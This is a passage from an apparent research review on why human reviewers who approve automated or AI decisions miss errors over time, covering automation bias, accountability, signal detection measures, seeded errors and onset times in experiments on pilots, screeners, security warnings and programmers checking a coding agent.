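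None of the participants had to approve a queue of automated decisions, so the figures don't measure how much motivation a reviewer loses. They are more relevant to rotation, because advisers who occasionally place job seekers without the algorithm to keep up their skills may find that work duller than they did before they had the algorithm. The researchers still recommend alternating between solo and AI-assisted work, and suggest starting the day with demanding solo tasks and leaving AI-assisted ones for later. An adviser would then place a few job seekers by hand before starting the approvals.

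The effect of AI also depends on what people have left to do. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that a passive role in the early, creative part of a task can reduce workers' satisfaction and the quality of their work, and that stronger writers may suffer more. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found work more meaningful when they took an active part in decisions and remained accountable for the results. According to *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age*, working with AI can increase engagement if it makes the work more meaningful. These findings are a reason to worry about reviewers who only approve finished outputs, because their role is passive.

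### Accountability as a remedy

Accountability means that people expect to have to explain their decisions to someone. It could counter social loafing in particular, because people loaf more when nobody can identify their contribution.

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how accountability affects people who use an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. They missed fewer events that the aid had failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Wilkins cites this result in a thesis on accountability in work with automation, but notes surprisingly little research on the subject.

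An experiment with professional pilots was less encouraging. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots know that their mistakes can kill people, so having to explain themselves to an experimenter may not have added much. Those who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did better, but this emerged only in a later analysis, and these pilots may simply have been more conscientious.

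Individual feedback has better support. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, told some of their 46 participants that a crewmate would monitor the same process. These people checked less and missed more failures than those working alone, but the effect was weaker if they expected feedback afterwards on their own monitoring. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, and two people then did better than one. An employer could similarly tell each reviewer which errors they had caught and missed, which would also raise the feedback rating in Hackman and Oldham's formula.

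It matters what people are accountable for. The employees who processed Robodebt notices were accountable for how many they processed, which gave them a reason not to check. Accountability for accuracy could also backfire if reviewers don't have enough time, because they might work longer hours and end up exhausted. One workshop group linked its bad experience partly to feeling responsible for errors in a pile of tests that nobody could finish.

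Employers may also discourage overrides by asking reviewers to justify only those decisions. In a batch of 100 placements with three errors, an adviser who catches all three would have to write three explanations, while one who approves everything would write none. An override also puts the adviser's own judgement on record, whereas an adviser who approves a wrong placement can say that the algorithm got it wrong too. An adviser who is only 60% sure of an error may decide that overriding the placement isn't worth the trouble.

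But discouraging overrides isn't always harmful. The recruiters with the nearly perfect tool rejected about 15% of its advice, almost always wrongly. Having to give a reason might have made them reconsider. The rule is more dangerous where reviewers have information the system lacks, such as an illness recorded only in a job seeker's notes.

An employer could avoid the imbalance by asking advisers to briefly explain five randomly chosen decisions in every hundred, whether they approved or overrode them. Both advisers would then write the same number of explanations, and the one who approves everything would sometimes have to explain an approval without having read the file.

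## How to tell the three states apart in a record of approvals

An adviser who can't explain an approval probably didn't read the file, but that doesn't show why they didn't read it. Learned carelessness, exhaustion and loss of motivation all end in the same click on "approve", and so does a careful check of a correct output. If 3% of outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, so a high approval rate may only mean that the system is usually right.

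Records of checking can be just as ambiguous. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use generative AI to draft documents, respondents checked an average of 70% of the drafted content, although most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. The survey doesn't show whether they skimmed only the passages that rarely go wrong or had become complacent.

### Hits and false alarms

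Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer or the other. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it to study how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. For approvals, the hit rate *H* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Earlier formulas used *c* for the hit rate, but *c* has a different meaning in signal detection theory.

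The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but some look fine and some correct ones look suspicious. In the simplest version, the impressions from each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the reviewer rejects any output that looks worse than some threshold. Two numbers then describe the reviewer:

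- Sensitivity, *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At zero, the reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones.
- The criterion, *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)], is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A positive value means that the reviewer is reluctant to reject.

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the normal distribution, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that share lies. Half of the distribution lies below the mean, so z(0.50) = 0. Other values are z(0.80) ≈ 0.84 and z(0.10) ≈ −1.28.

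Suppose a reviewer starts by rejecting 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. Then *d′* ≈ 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and *c* ≈ −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. Months later, the reviewer rejects only half of the wrong outputs. The table shows three ways this could happen, with approvals and misses for 1,000 outputs, 30 of them wrong.

| Reviewer | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | Approval rate | Wrong outputs approved |
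|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 88% | 6 |
| More reluctant to reject | 0.50 | 0.017 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 97% | 15 |
| Less able to spot errors | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 89% | 15 |
| Reads five files in eight, approves the rest unread | 0.50 | 0.06 | 1.53 | 0.77 | 92% | 15 |

The more reluctant reviewer has the same approval rate as a perfect one. They also make about 32 mistakes, down from 103 at the start, because most of the early mistakes were false alarms. A manager who tracks accuracy would see an improvement even though more than twice as many errors got through. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) also warns that accuracy and agreement with an AI system can hide a change in how much evidence people require.

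When the reviewer becomes less able to spot errors, the approval rate hardly changes. The criterion, *c*, rises from 0.22 to 0.64 even though the reviewer rejects as many correct outputs as before. This happens because *c* is measured from the midpoint between the averages for correct and incorrect outputs, and that midpoint shifts when the averages move closer together. A higher *c* alone therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer has become more reluctant to reject outputs.

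Real figures can be much worse than these. In an experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an aid's recommended manoeuvre 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong. That gives a hit rate of 43%, a false-alarm rate of 25% and a *d′* of only about 0.5, though this is a rough estimate because it comes from group averages.

### Why these numbers do not identify a state

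All three states could raise the criterion. A careless reviewer expects outputs to be correct, an unmotivated one may want to avoid the paperwork of an override, and a tired one may choose the easier answer. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that people become more reluctant to report a signal over time more because of motivation and effort than because of any loss of perception.

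A higher criterion can also be correct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold, which simplifies to

β = (share of correct outputs / share of wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

A reviewer should reject an output when the impression it gives is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. The best criterion is *c* = ln(β) / *d′*. If a false alarm costs $25, a miss costs $500 and 3% of outputs are wrong, the best criterion for this reviewer is about 0.23, almost exactly where they started. If the system improved until only 0.5% were wrong, the best criterion would be about 1.08, almost exactly where the more reluctant reviewer ended up. The same record could therefore come from someone who had adjusted sensibly to a better system or from someone who wrongly assumed that it had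 improved.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of about 75 years of research, describes a similar adjustment in monitoring tasks. People may first overestimate how often signals occur, then respond less as they learn the true rate. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation.

A fall in sensitivity is just as ambiguous. Exhaustion could cause it by making files harder to understand, but so could any reason for not opening them. The reviewer in the last row of the table judges the files they read as well as before but approves three files in eight unread, which lowers their measured *d′* from 2.12 to 1.53. Klein and Feltmate make the same point about lapses, periods when a person stops responding. Lapses lower both hits and false alarms, which can look like reduced sensitivity and a stricter criterion. When researchers reanalysed one large data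 set with a method that allowed for lapses, the evidence for a loss of sensitivity disappeared.

If the software logs which files a reviewer opened, an analyst can calculate *H* and *F* for those files alone. For this reviewer, *H* and *F* would still be 0.80 and 0.10.

Very rare false alarms can also make *d′* seem to decline when a reviewer has only become more reluctant to reject outputs. That reluctance should lower both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but a false-alarm rate near zero can't fall much further, so only the hit rate visibly drops. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched for words naming four-legged animals. Some lists also included lures, which named animals without four legs. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers counted every word, but not when they compared only the targets with the lures. An employment service could use lures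 too, such as placements that look odd but are correct.

The formulas also fail if a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A standard correction adds half a rejection to each count and one output to each total. But if a reviewer approves 970 correct and 30 wrong outputs without reading them, this correction gives the reviewer a *d′* of about 1.1 instead of zero, only because the two groups differ in size. Using equal numbers of correct and wrong test cases would avoid this.

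### What each state predicts

Telling the states apart requires evidence about how the reviewer works and what changes the way they work. Researchers have examined the predictions marked "tested" in the table by creating conditions likely to produce the relevant state, such as a sleepless night. The other predictions are inferences from the definitions.

| Evidence | Learned carelessness | Exhaustion | Loss of motivation |
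|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Falls as uneventful approvals accumulate | Rises or becomes erratic (tested: rose after a sleepless night) | Short, except for files the reviewer cares about |
| Information opened | Falls, starting with sources that never revealed an error (tested: mixed results) | Holds up while the reviewer makes an extra effort, then falls (tested: held up for one night) | Falls where nobody would notice (tested: fell when people believed a partner was also checking) |
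| Change within a shift | Small | Gets worse towards the end (tested: mixed results) | Low from the first file |
| Recovery after rest | None | Clear (tested: mixed results) | Little |
| Response to a discovered error | Checks more (tested: supported) | Wants to check more but may not manage it | Little, unless the reviewer has to answer for it |
| Response to incentives | Weak if the bonus is for errors found, stronger if it is for reading files | Improves briefly | Improves quickly and for as long as the reward lasts |

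The prediction about bonuses follows from what each adviser believes about the error rate. With a €20 bonus for each error found, an adviser who has lost motivation but knows that 3% of placements are wrong can expect up to 60 cents per file. A careless adviser who thinks that only 0.1% are wrong expects two cents, so the bonus changes little. Paying both advisers to read files, whether or not they find errors, should remove this difference.

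Recovery after a break is weaker evidence of exhaustion than it seems, because interruptions that give little rest can also help. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth found that a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decline in detection, but so could a telephone call. Feedback on performance also helped. Urging people to be more attentive had no effect, which counts somewhat against loss of motivation as the cause, although a reward might have worked better than an appeal.

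The best-supported prediction is that people check more after discovering an error, as the Berlin students did when their aid failed early. In the clinicians' survey, people who had seen more errors checked more thoroughly, but this is only a correlation, and people who check more will find more errors.

Review time is easy to record but misleading on its own. *Check the box!* describes an experiment on AI-based personnel selection that measured time, clicks and pages opened. On average, people who had been warned about system errors spent less time on one level of information than the control group (121 seconds compared with 234), but more time on its details (74 seconds compared with 48). Times varied widely within each group, so these averages are only an illustration.

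Asking reviewers also has limits. Merritt and colleagues developed a questionnaire on attitudes to monitoring automation. Its scores correlated moderately with how often 475 online respondents said they would monitor systems in invented scenarios, but a careless reviewer might sincerely say they would check often.

### Cases that do not fit

A rested reviewer may open every file and take nothing in, as some of the Berlin students did. The log then shows full checking at a normal pace, and the only sign of a problem is the errors they miss. Their mind may be wandering because the work is dull, or they may be opening files without paying attention because they expect them to be fine or no longer care what they contain. An occasional question straight after an approval, such as how long the job seeker has been out of work, would show whether they had taken in the file. If a reward improved their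 answers at once, loss of motivation would be a more likely explanation.

A tired reviewer may check more than usual, as students did after a night without sleep. A record of time spent and files opened could make them look like the best person on the team, but more checking doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Joint contributions of metacognition and self-beliefs to uncertainty-guided checking behavior*, people judged moving dots on a screen and could replay them before answering. They replayed difficult displays more often, but were less accurate after checking than when they answered immediately. The dots appeared in different places in each replay, which may have confused them. Finding out whether a tired reviewer's extra checking helps would require comparing their hits and false alarms with those from a rested day.

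A reviewer in none of the three states can also have a very poor record if their quota leaves them too little time. If they have ten seconds per file and reading one properly takes two minutes, they can properly read only one file in twelve. Even if they are as good as the reviewer at the start of the example, their hit rate will be about 7% and their *d′* about 0.9.

Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as part of the working environment, separate from the reviewer's own states. They warn that it can deprive people of the knowledge they need and, in extreme cases, of the chance to intervene. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. An employer should therefore rule out the quota as the cause before blaming the reviewer. The simplest test is to lift the quota for a few days. A reviewer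 held back only by time should start reading files immediately, while a careless or unmotivated one would probably continue much as before.

Loss of skill is another possible explanation. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish a reviewer who defers to a tool from one whose ability has declined. They cite a study in which doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before AI assistance was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, though effort or the mix of patients might also have changed. Gan and Gan propose testing people on the same task with and without the tool. An adviser who places job seekers well without seeing the algorithm's choice, but rarely corrects its mistakes, still has the skill but isn't using it.

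### How the states may feed one another

A reviewer can be in more than one state at once, and one state could lead to another. A tired reviewer might skip the notes on a Friday afternoon to get through the queue. If nothing bad follows, they may skip them again on Monday when rested, so exhaustion would have started a careless habit. A reviewer who has stopped reading files also stops finding errors, and the work may then seem pointless. Forcing themselves to keep doing it could tire them. A strict quota could start this process, because it makes people skip checks, work without breaks and lose control over how they do the job.

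These routes are plausible but conjectural. The laboratory experiments on checking lasted hours, which is too short to observe tiredness turning into a lasting habit. Klein and Feltmate do expect several causes of declining vigilance to act at once, in proportions that vary with the situation.

One could test whether exhaustion starts careless habits by following new reviewers for several months. If it does, a reviewer who first skips certain checks late in a shift should later skip them in the mornings too. If the two are separate, the reviewer should keep doing those checks in the mornings.

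### Seeded errors

Calculating a hit rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and in an ordinary queue nobody knows this for certain. Seeded errors avoid this problem because they are planted deliberately. *The extended hollowed mind* suggests measuring how often people override them, along with how much time and effort people spend on checking and the quality of the evidence they consult.

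Airports already use this method. Software adds images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screener whether they caught the item. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many airports retrain screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate and let them return only after they pass a test. At the airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the inserted items.

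Some of those items were easy to recognise as fakes. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags and suitcases. A screener who learned to recognise the software's insertions could score highly and still miss a real gun.

Seeded errors can also be too easy. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in ten papers to test AI reviewers, and the first set was so basic that the models found them immediately. The researchers made harder ones by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, they removed the sentence that explained how the main outcome was calculated. An adviser's test should similarly include placements that are wrong only because of something in the notes.

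Seeding errors also changes the performance it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters, and the researchers added extra trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, the hit rate on the ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that appeared in most of the added trials. For the letter that appeared in few of them, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. This could help an employer who wants people to catch more errors, provided the seeded errors resemble the real ones, but the results no longer show how well reviewers would do without seeded errors.

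A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error, so the hit rate is incomplete without the false alarm rate. Gan and Gan therefore recommend including cases known to be correct. They calculate that, for a reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, 100 wrong and 100 correct cases would measure *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 2.12 to 1.28, but not a small change.

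It is hard to seed 100 errors without distorting the job. Adding 100 to a batch of 1,000 outputs would raise the error rate from 3% to almost 12%. Adding ten per 1,000 would raise it only to about 4%, but a reviewer who checks fifty outputs a day would need about 200 working days to see 100 of them. Pooling ten reviewers would cut this to about 20 days, but would show only how the group does on average.

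Some errors are hard to seed because people disagree about the right answer. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. They also note that testing whether reviewers catch errors takes far more expertise and money than a checklist, although an organisation could pass a checklist even if its reviewers catch nothing.

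To tell the states apart as well as measure the hit rate, an employer would have to choose when the seeded errors appear. Placing equally difficult errors in the first and last hours of a shift would test for exhaustion. Placing them before and after reviewers learn of a real mistake would test for learned carelessness, and comparing weeks with and without a bonus would test for loss of motivation. Each comparison splits an already small number of seeded errors, so it is more likely to explain a whole team's results than one adviser's.

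## How soon checking declines in experiments

An employer who compares the first hour of a shift with the last needs some idea of when checking starts to decline. Depending on the experiment, it declines after a few exposures, after about twenty minutes, gradually over three weeks, or not at all. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. In the older experiments, people monitored a process that ran by itself, so researchers counted minutes. When a reviewer approves outputs, each item stays available until they decide, so the number of items may matter more than the time.

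### Twenty minutes in a flight simulation

The figure of about twenty minutes comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

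The routine's reliability was constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others. Over the twelve ten-minute blocks, participants in the constant-reliability group caught 33% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, compared with 82% in the variable-reliability group. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

Both groups worked with a routine of constant reliability until the first switch at ten minutes, so there was no reason for them to differ before then. Comparing them could therefore hardly have revealed complacency that began much earlier, such as within five minutes.

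The constant group also included people whose routine was always poor, so its low score doesn't come only from people who had grown used to a nearly perfect system. This fits poorly with the theory of learned carelessness, which says that people become careless after a period without errors. But people who overlooked the routine's misses may never have realised how poor it was.

When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the malfunctions, however reliable the routine was.

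Most automation that people rely on doesn't fail several times in half an hour. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman had people monitor a system that failed only once in a 30-minute session, either early or late. Fewer people noticed the failure when it came late. Each person had only one failure to notice or miss, so the result doesn't show when any one person's attention slipped.

People also differ in how well they monitor. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment in which 40 students steered, managed fuel and monitored an automated system in two 40-minute sessions. Those who scored above the median on a questionnaire about complacency potential monitored less well. They also steered less well, so they may have been less engaged in general, and they tended to score higher on a measure of proneness to boredom. An average onset of twenty minutes could therefore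 include some people who stop checking almost at once and others who never stop.

### Two hours at a radar screen

Four years earlier, Thackray and Touchstone had looked for complacency and found almost none (*A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, 1989). Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. It showed 16 aircraft on two flight paths, and the students had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced such pairs. It announced 22 of the 24 pairs, missing one in the first half hour and one near the end.

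The students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 pairs that it missed (two for each of 20 students). The students without the aid caught 36 of the same 40. Everyone caught the early pair, but five students with the aid and four without it missed the late one, which came in the last half hour.

Detection declined about equally in both groups, so two hours at the screen explains the decline better than reliance on the aid does. On a nine-point scale, the students' average self-rated tiredness rose from about 5 to 7, and their boredom from about 3 to 6.

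The aid made the most difference near the start, the opposite of what Thackray and Touchstone had predicted. Students with the aid took an average of 28 seconds to notice the early pair it missed, compared with 14 seconds for those without it. For the late pair, the times were 26 and 24 seconds. The gap narrowed because the unaided students had slowed down. If the early delay came from relying on the aid, students had begun to rely on it after only a handful of correct announcements.

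The aid missed only two pairs per student, so the experiment was a weak test. It could easily have failed to detect a real difference of 20 percentage points in the share of students who caught the late pair, though it probably would have detected one as large as the 49 points in the flight simulation. The instructions may also have helped students catch the misses. The researchers had told students with the aid that this was an important part of their task, and suspected that they took it seriously.

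### Approval with nothing else to do

These experiments are hard to apply to a review queue, because monitoring suffered most when people had other tasks, and a reviewer may have no task except the queue. If complacency depends on competing work, an adviser who spends the whole day approving placements might be fairly safe from it.

But an adviser has to open and read a job seeker's notes, and the time spent on one file leaves less for the rest of the queue. The adviser could feel this time pressure even without a quota, simply from wanting to finish.

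People also find competing tasks for themselves. In the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, one person described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. Laboratory experiments exclude such distractions, which may be one reason people with a single task did so well in them.

Lapses of attention are also easier to recover from in a queue than at a radar screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use signals that soon vanish, whereas a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. A reviewer whose mind has wandered can look at the file again, so the lapse matters less than when they decide they have looked enough.

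Some of the experiments described earlier more closely resemble approving automated decisions, because people could verify one diagnosis at a time. In the simulated chemical plant, people who worked alone also had two other tasks, but they did not check less as the session went on. Competing work therefore doesn't always make checking decline.

### Rare errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare, even if each item stays on the screen until they respond. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Becker and colleagues cite studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners. Drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when these become rare.

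The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a much larger effect in a luggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An adviser could likewise learn to spot a common mistake, such as an outdated address, and still miss a rare one.

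These studies compare error rates, so they don't show when checking starts to decline. People need some experience to learn that targets are rare, and chance affects how quickly they learn it. If 3% of outputs contain errors, about one reviewer in five will have no errors in their first 50 outputs. That reviewer might conclude on the first day that the system hardly ever fails.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) summarises earlier work in which rarity usually lowered both hits and false alarms and made people give up a search sooner. This suggests that people become more reluctant to report a target, not less able to see one. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many misses are hasty responses that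 they can correct if given the chance. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of searches and attributed most misses to mind wandering.

Which remedy works depends on why reviewers miss errors. A button for undoing the last approval would help a reviewer who clicked too fast and noticed straight afterwards, but not one who wasn't paying attention. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing the tendency to miss rare targets. Making people respond more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection of the rare ones, and they also produced more false alarms.

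### Security warnings

The shortest onset times come from research on computer security warnings. In *Your Memory is Working Against You*, Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues (2016) tracked people's eyes and found that habituation begins after only a few exposures to a warning and then progresses quickly.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed the process for longer. For five days in a row, 15 people lay in a brain scanner and looked at 40 different warnings, four times each per day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed in appearance. Each appeared for three seconds, and participants rated how severe its content was. Over each day's four showings, activity in visual areas of the brain fell, and people's eyes settled on the warnings fewer times. Both measures partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent a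 decline over the week.

People can respond less to a warning and still read it. The participants' eyes settled on each warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth, a fall of about 19%. Part of the fall may be skill, because people can take in a familiar warning with fewer glances. The participants also had nothing to approve and could not make a wrong decision.

Vance and colleagues therefore ran a field experiment much closer to approval work. Each weekday for three weeks, students downloaded three apps to their own phones and ranked them. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students not to install any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos, and had tested whether they knew these four. The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of 4.7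 warnings a day, and about 37% of the warnings listed a risky permission.

At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, this had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing appearance.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to these decisions, from which one can work out roughly how fast a typical student with unchanging warnings declined:

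| Warnings seen so far | Chance of refusing a risky app |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 35 | 76% |
| 71 (about the three-week average) | 54% |

The decline is barely visible after two days and large after three weeks. The model assumes a smooth decline, so it can't show whether individual students suddenly gave up. The figures also leave out a partial recovery after a day or more without warnings.

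More than a third of the warnings gave a reason to refuse, so rarity can't explain why students accepted so many risky apps. Habituation explains part of it, since refusals fell more slowly when the warnings' appearance changed. But they still fell by 11 percentage points among students whose warnings kept changing. These students may have learned carelessness because the apps were actually safe to install, or they may have grown tired of the exercise.

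An approval prompt usually looks the same each time even though its content changes, and people can miss the change. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment in which people saw a dialog box many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% of them noticed the new text immediately.

Reviewers may also be habituated before they start the job. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on how habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, even when people can consciously tell the two apart. A new reviewer's first approval prompt may look like thousands of dialog boxes they have already dismissed.

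### Programmers and a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* followed its interviews with an experiment in which 36 participants had to accept or correct an AI agent's work. The agent wrote six short Python functions for each participant, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and one had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

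Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high in those 43 cases as in the cases where they fixed the defect.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often what they did could not have revealed the defect. For example, one function added up a gym member's charges and ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 23 cases, participants did only generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they did not realise what it meant.

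Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking.

Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct function came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people alert and that a single success may be enough to undo this.

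Only six people contributed to the 9%, so two or three more catches would have noticeably changed the result. The difference is only just statistically significant. The defects also varied widely in difficulty, with between 8% and 75% of participants fixing each one, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

Another reason for caution is that participants fixed about 40% of silent defects overall, whether these came before or after the visible failure. If a failure makes people more alert only for a while, the rate should then fall back to around 40%, not to 9%. Either the correct function left people less careful than they were at the start, or the 9% is partly due to chance.

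Earlier experiments also gave conflicting results on how long a failure keeps people alert. The Berlin students who saw their aid fail early checked more for the rest of the session. But Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which students did not use an automated system any less after it failed, and a third of pilots in a follow-up kept using it the whole time it was failing.

### Better in the second round

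Participants in the coding experiment fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. If checking simply declined over time, the second-round results should have been worse. The researchers had randomised which tasks came first, so easier tasks are an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three functions had performed. One participant, who had expected to pass all three but failed one, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Practice may have helped too, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the feedback because everyone got the feedback.

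Participants went beyond the required checks about as often in the second round (91% of cases) as in the first (92%). But their tests more often targeted a requirement that could fail. They recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%, an improvement that a count of checks would not have shown.

The rise suggests that feedback can outweigh any decline over six tasks, but it doesn't show that reviewers improve with time on the job. Two out of every three functions were defective, and participants soon learned what they had missed. An adviser who approves placements with a 3% error rate and never hears about the wrong ones has neither advantage. The experiment also had no long run of uneventful approvals, which is when people would be expected to learn carelessness.

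It also provides a little evidence about longer periods. Participants with more experience of AI agents did not miss more defects, as would be expected if months of using such tools taught people to check less, though 36 people are too few to rule out an effect. Skill in Python mattered more. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and the six beginners 17%, so a missed defect often reflected how much people knew, regardless of how careless, tired or unmotivated they were.

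Other recent work on AI outputs has mostly measured attitudes. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly used an AI assistant for literature reviews that made them stop and confirm its work at certain points. Afterwards, 22 of them rated their trust in its unchecked summaries at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some people may be willing to skip checks almost from the start, which would leave little room for a decline. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that they overestimated their ability to check AI answers. Neither study counted checks from one output to the next.

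A longer experiment could use measures that Mitchell and colleagues propose for people who oversee AI agents. They suggest recording whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

### Onset times compared

In the table, "approval" means that people accepted or rejected one item at a time. "Monitoring" means that they watched a continuing process.

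| Experiment | Task | When a decline appeared | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Monitoring, with two other tasks | After about 20 minutes, with constant reliability | Malfunctions caught |
| Molloy and Parasuraman | Monitoring for a single failure | Within 30 minutes | People who noticed the failure |
| Thackray and Touchstone | Monitoring, with no separate task | In the last half hour of two hours, with or without an aid | Aircraft pairs noticed |
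| Cymek, Jahn and Manzey | Approval, with two other tasks | Slight fall over 48 minutes (144 diagnoses) with a supposed partner, slight rise alone | Readings opened |
| Wolfe and colleagues | Searching one image at a time | No onset time, since the study compared common and rare targets | Targets missed |
| Anderson and colleagues | Looking at warnings | After a few exposures | Eye movements |
| Vance and colleagues, in the scanner | Looking at warnings and rating them | Within four showings on the same day, and over five days | Brain activity and eye movements |
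| Vance and colleagues, in the field | Approval | Gradually over three weeks (about 71 warnings) | Risky apps refused |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | Approval, with the option to correct | Possibly after one correct output, but with a rise between rounds | Silent defects fixed |

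## What records from working review queues show

People in experiments know they are being studied, and most experiments on checking last only a few hours. Records from real review queues cover months of ordinary work and far more decisions. But they rarely show which outputs were wrong, so researchers can tell how often reviewers approved outputs, and sometimes how fast, but usually not how many errors they missed.

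### Alerts in primary care

Medical record software shows clinicians alerts, such as a reminder that a vaccine is due or a warning that two drugs interact, which they can accept or override. Carelessness here would show up as a high override rate, because the easy click is "dismiss" rather than "approve" as in most review queues. In earlier research, clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were justified, because clinicians often have information about a patient that the software lacks.

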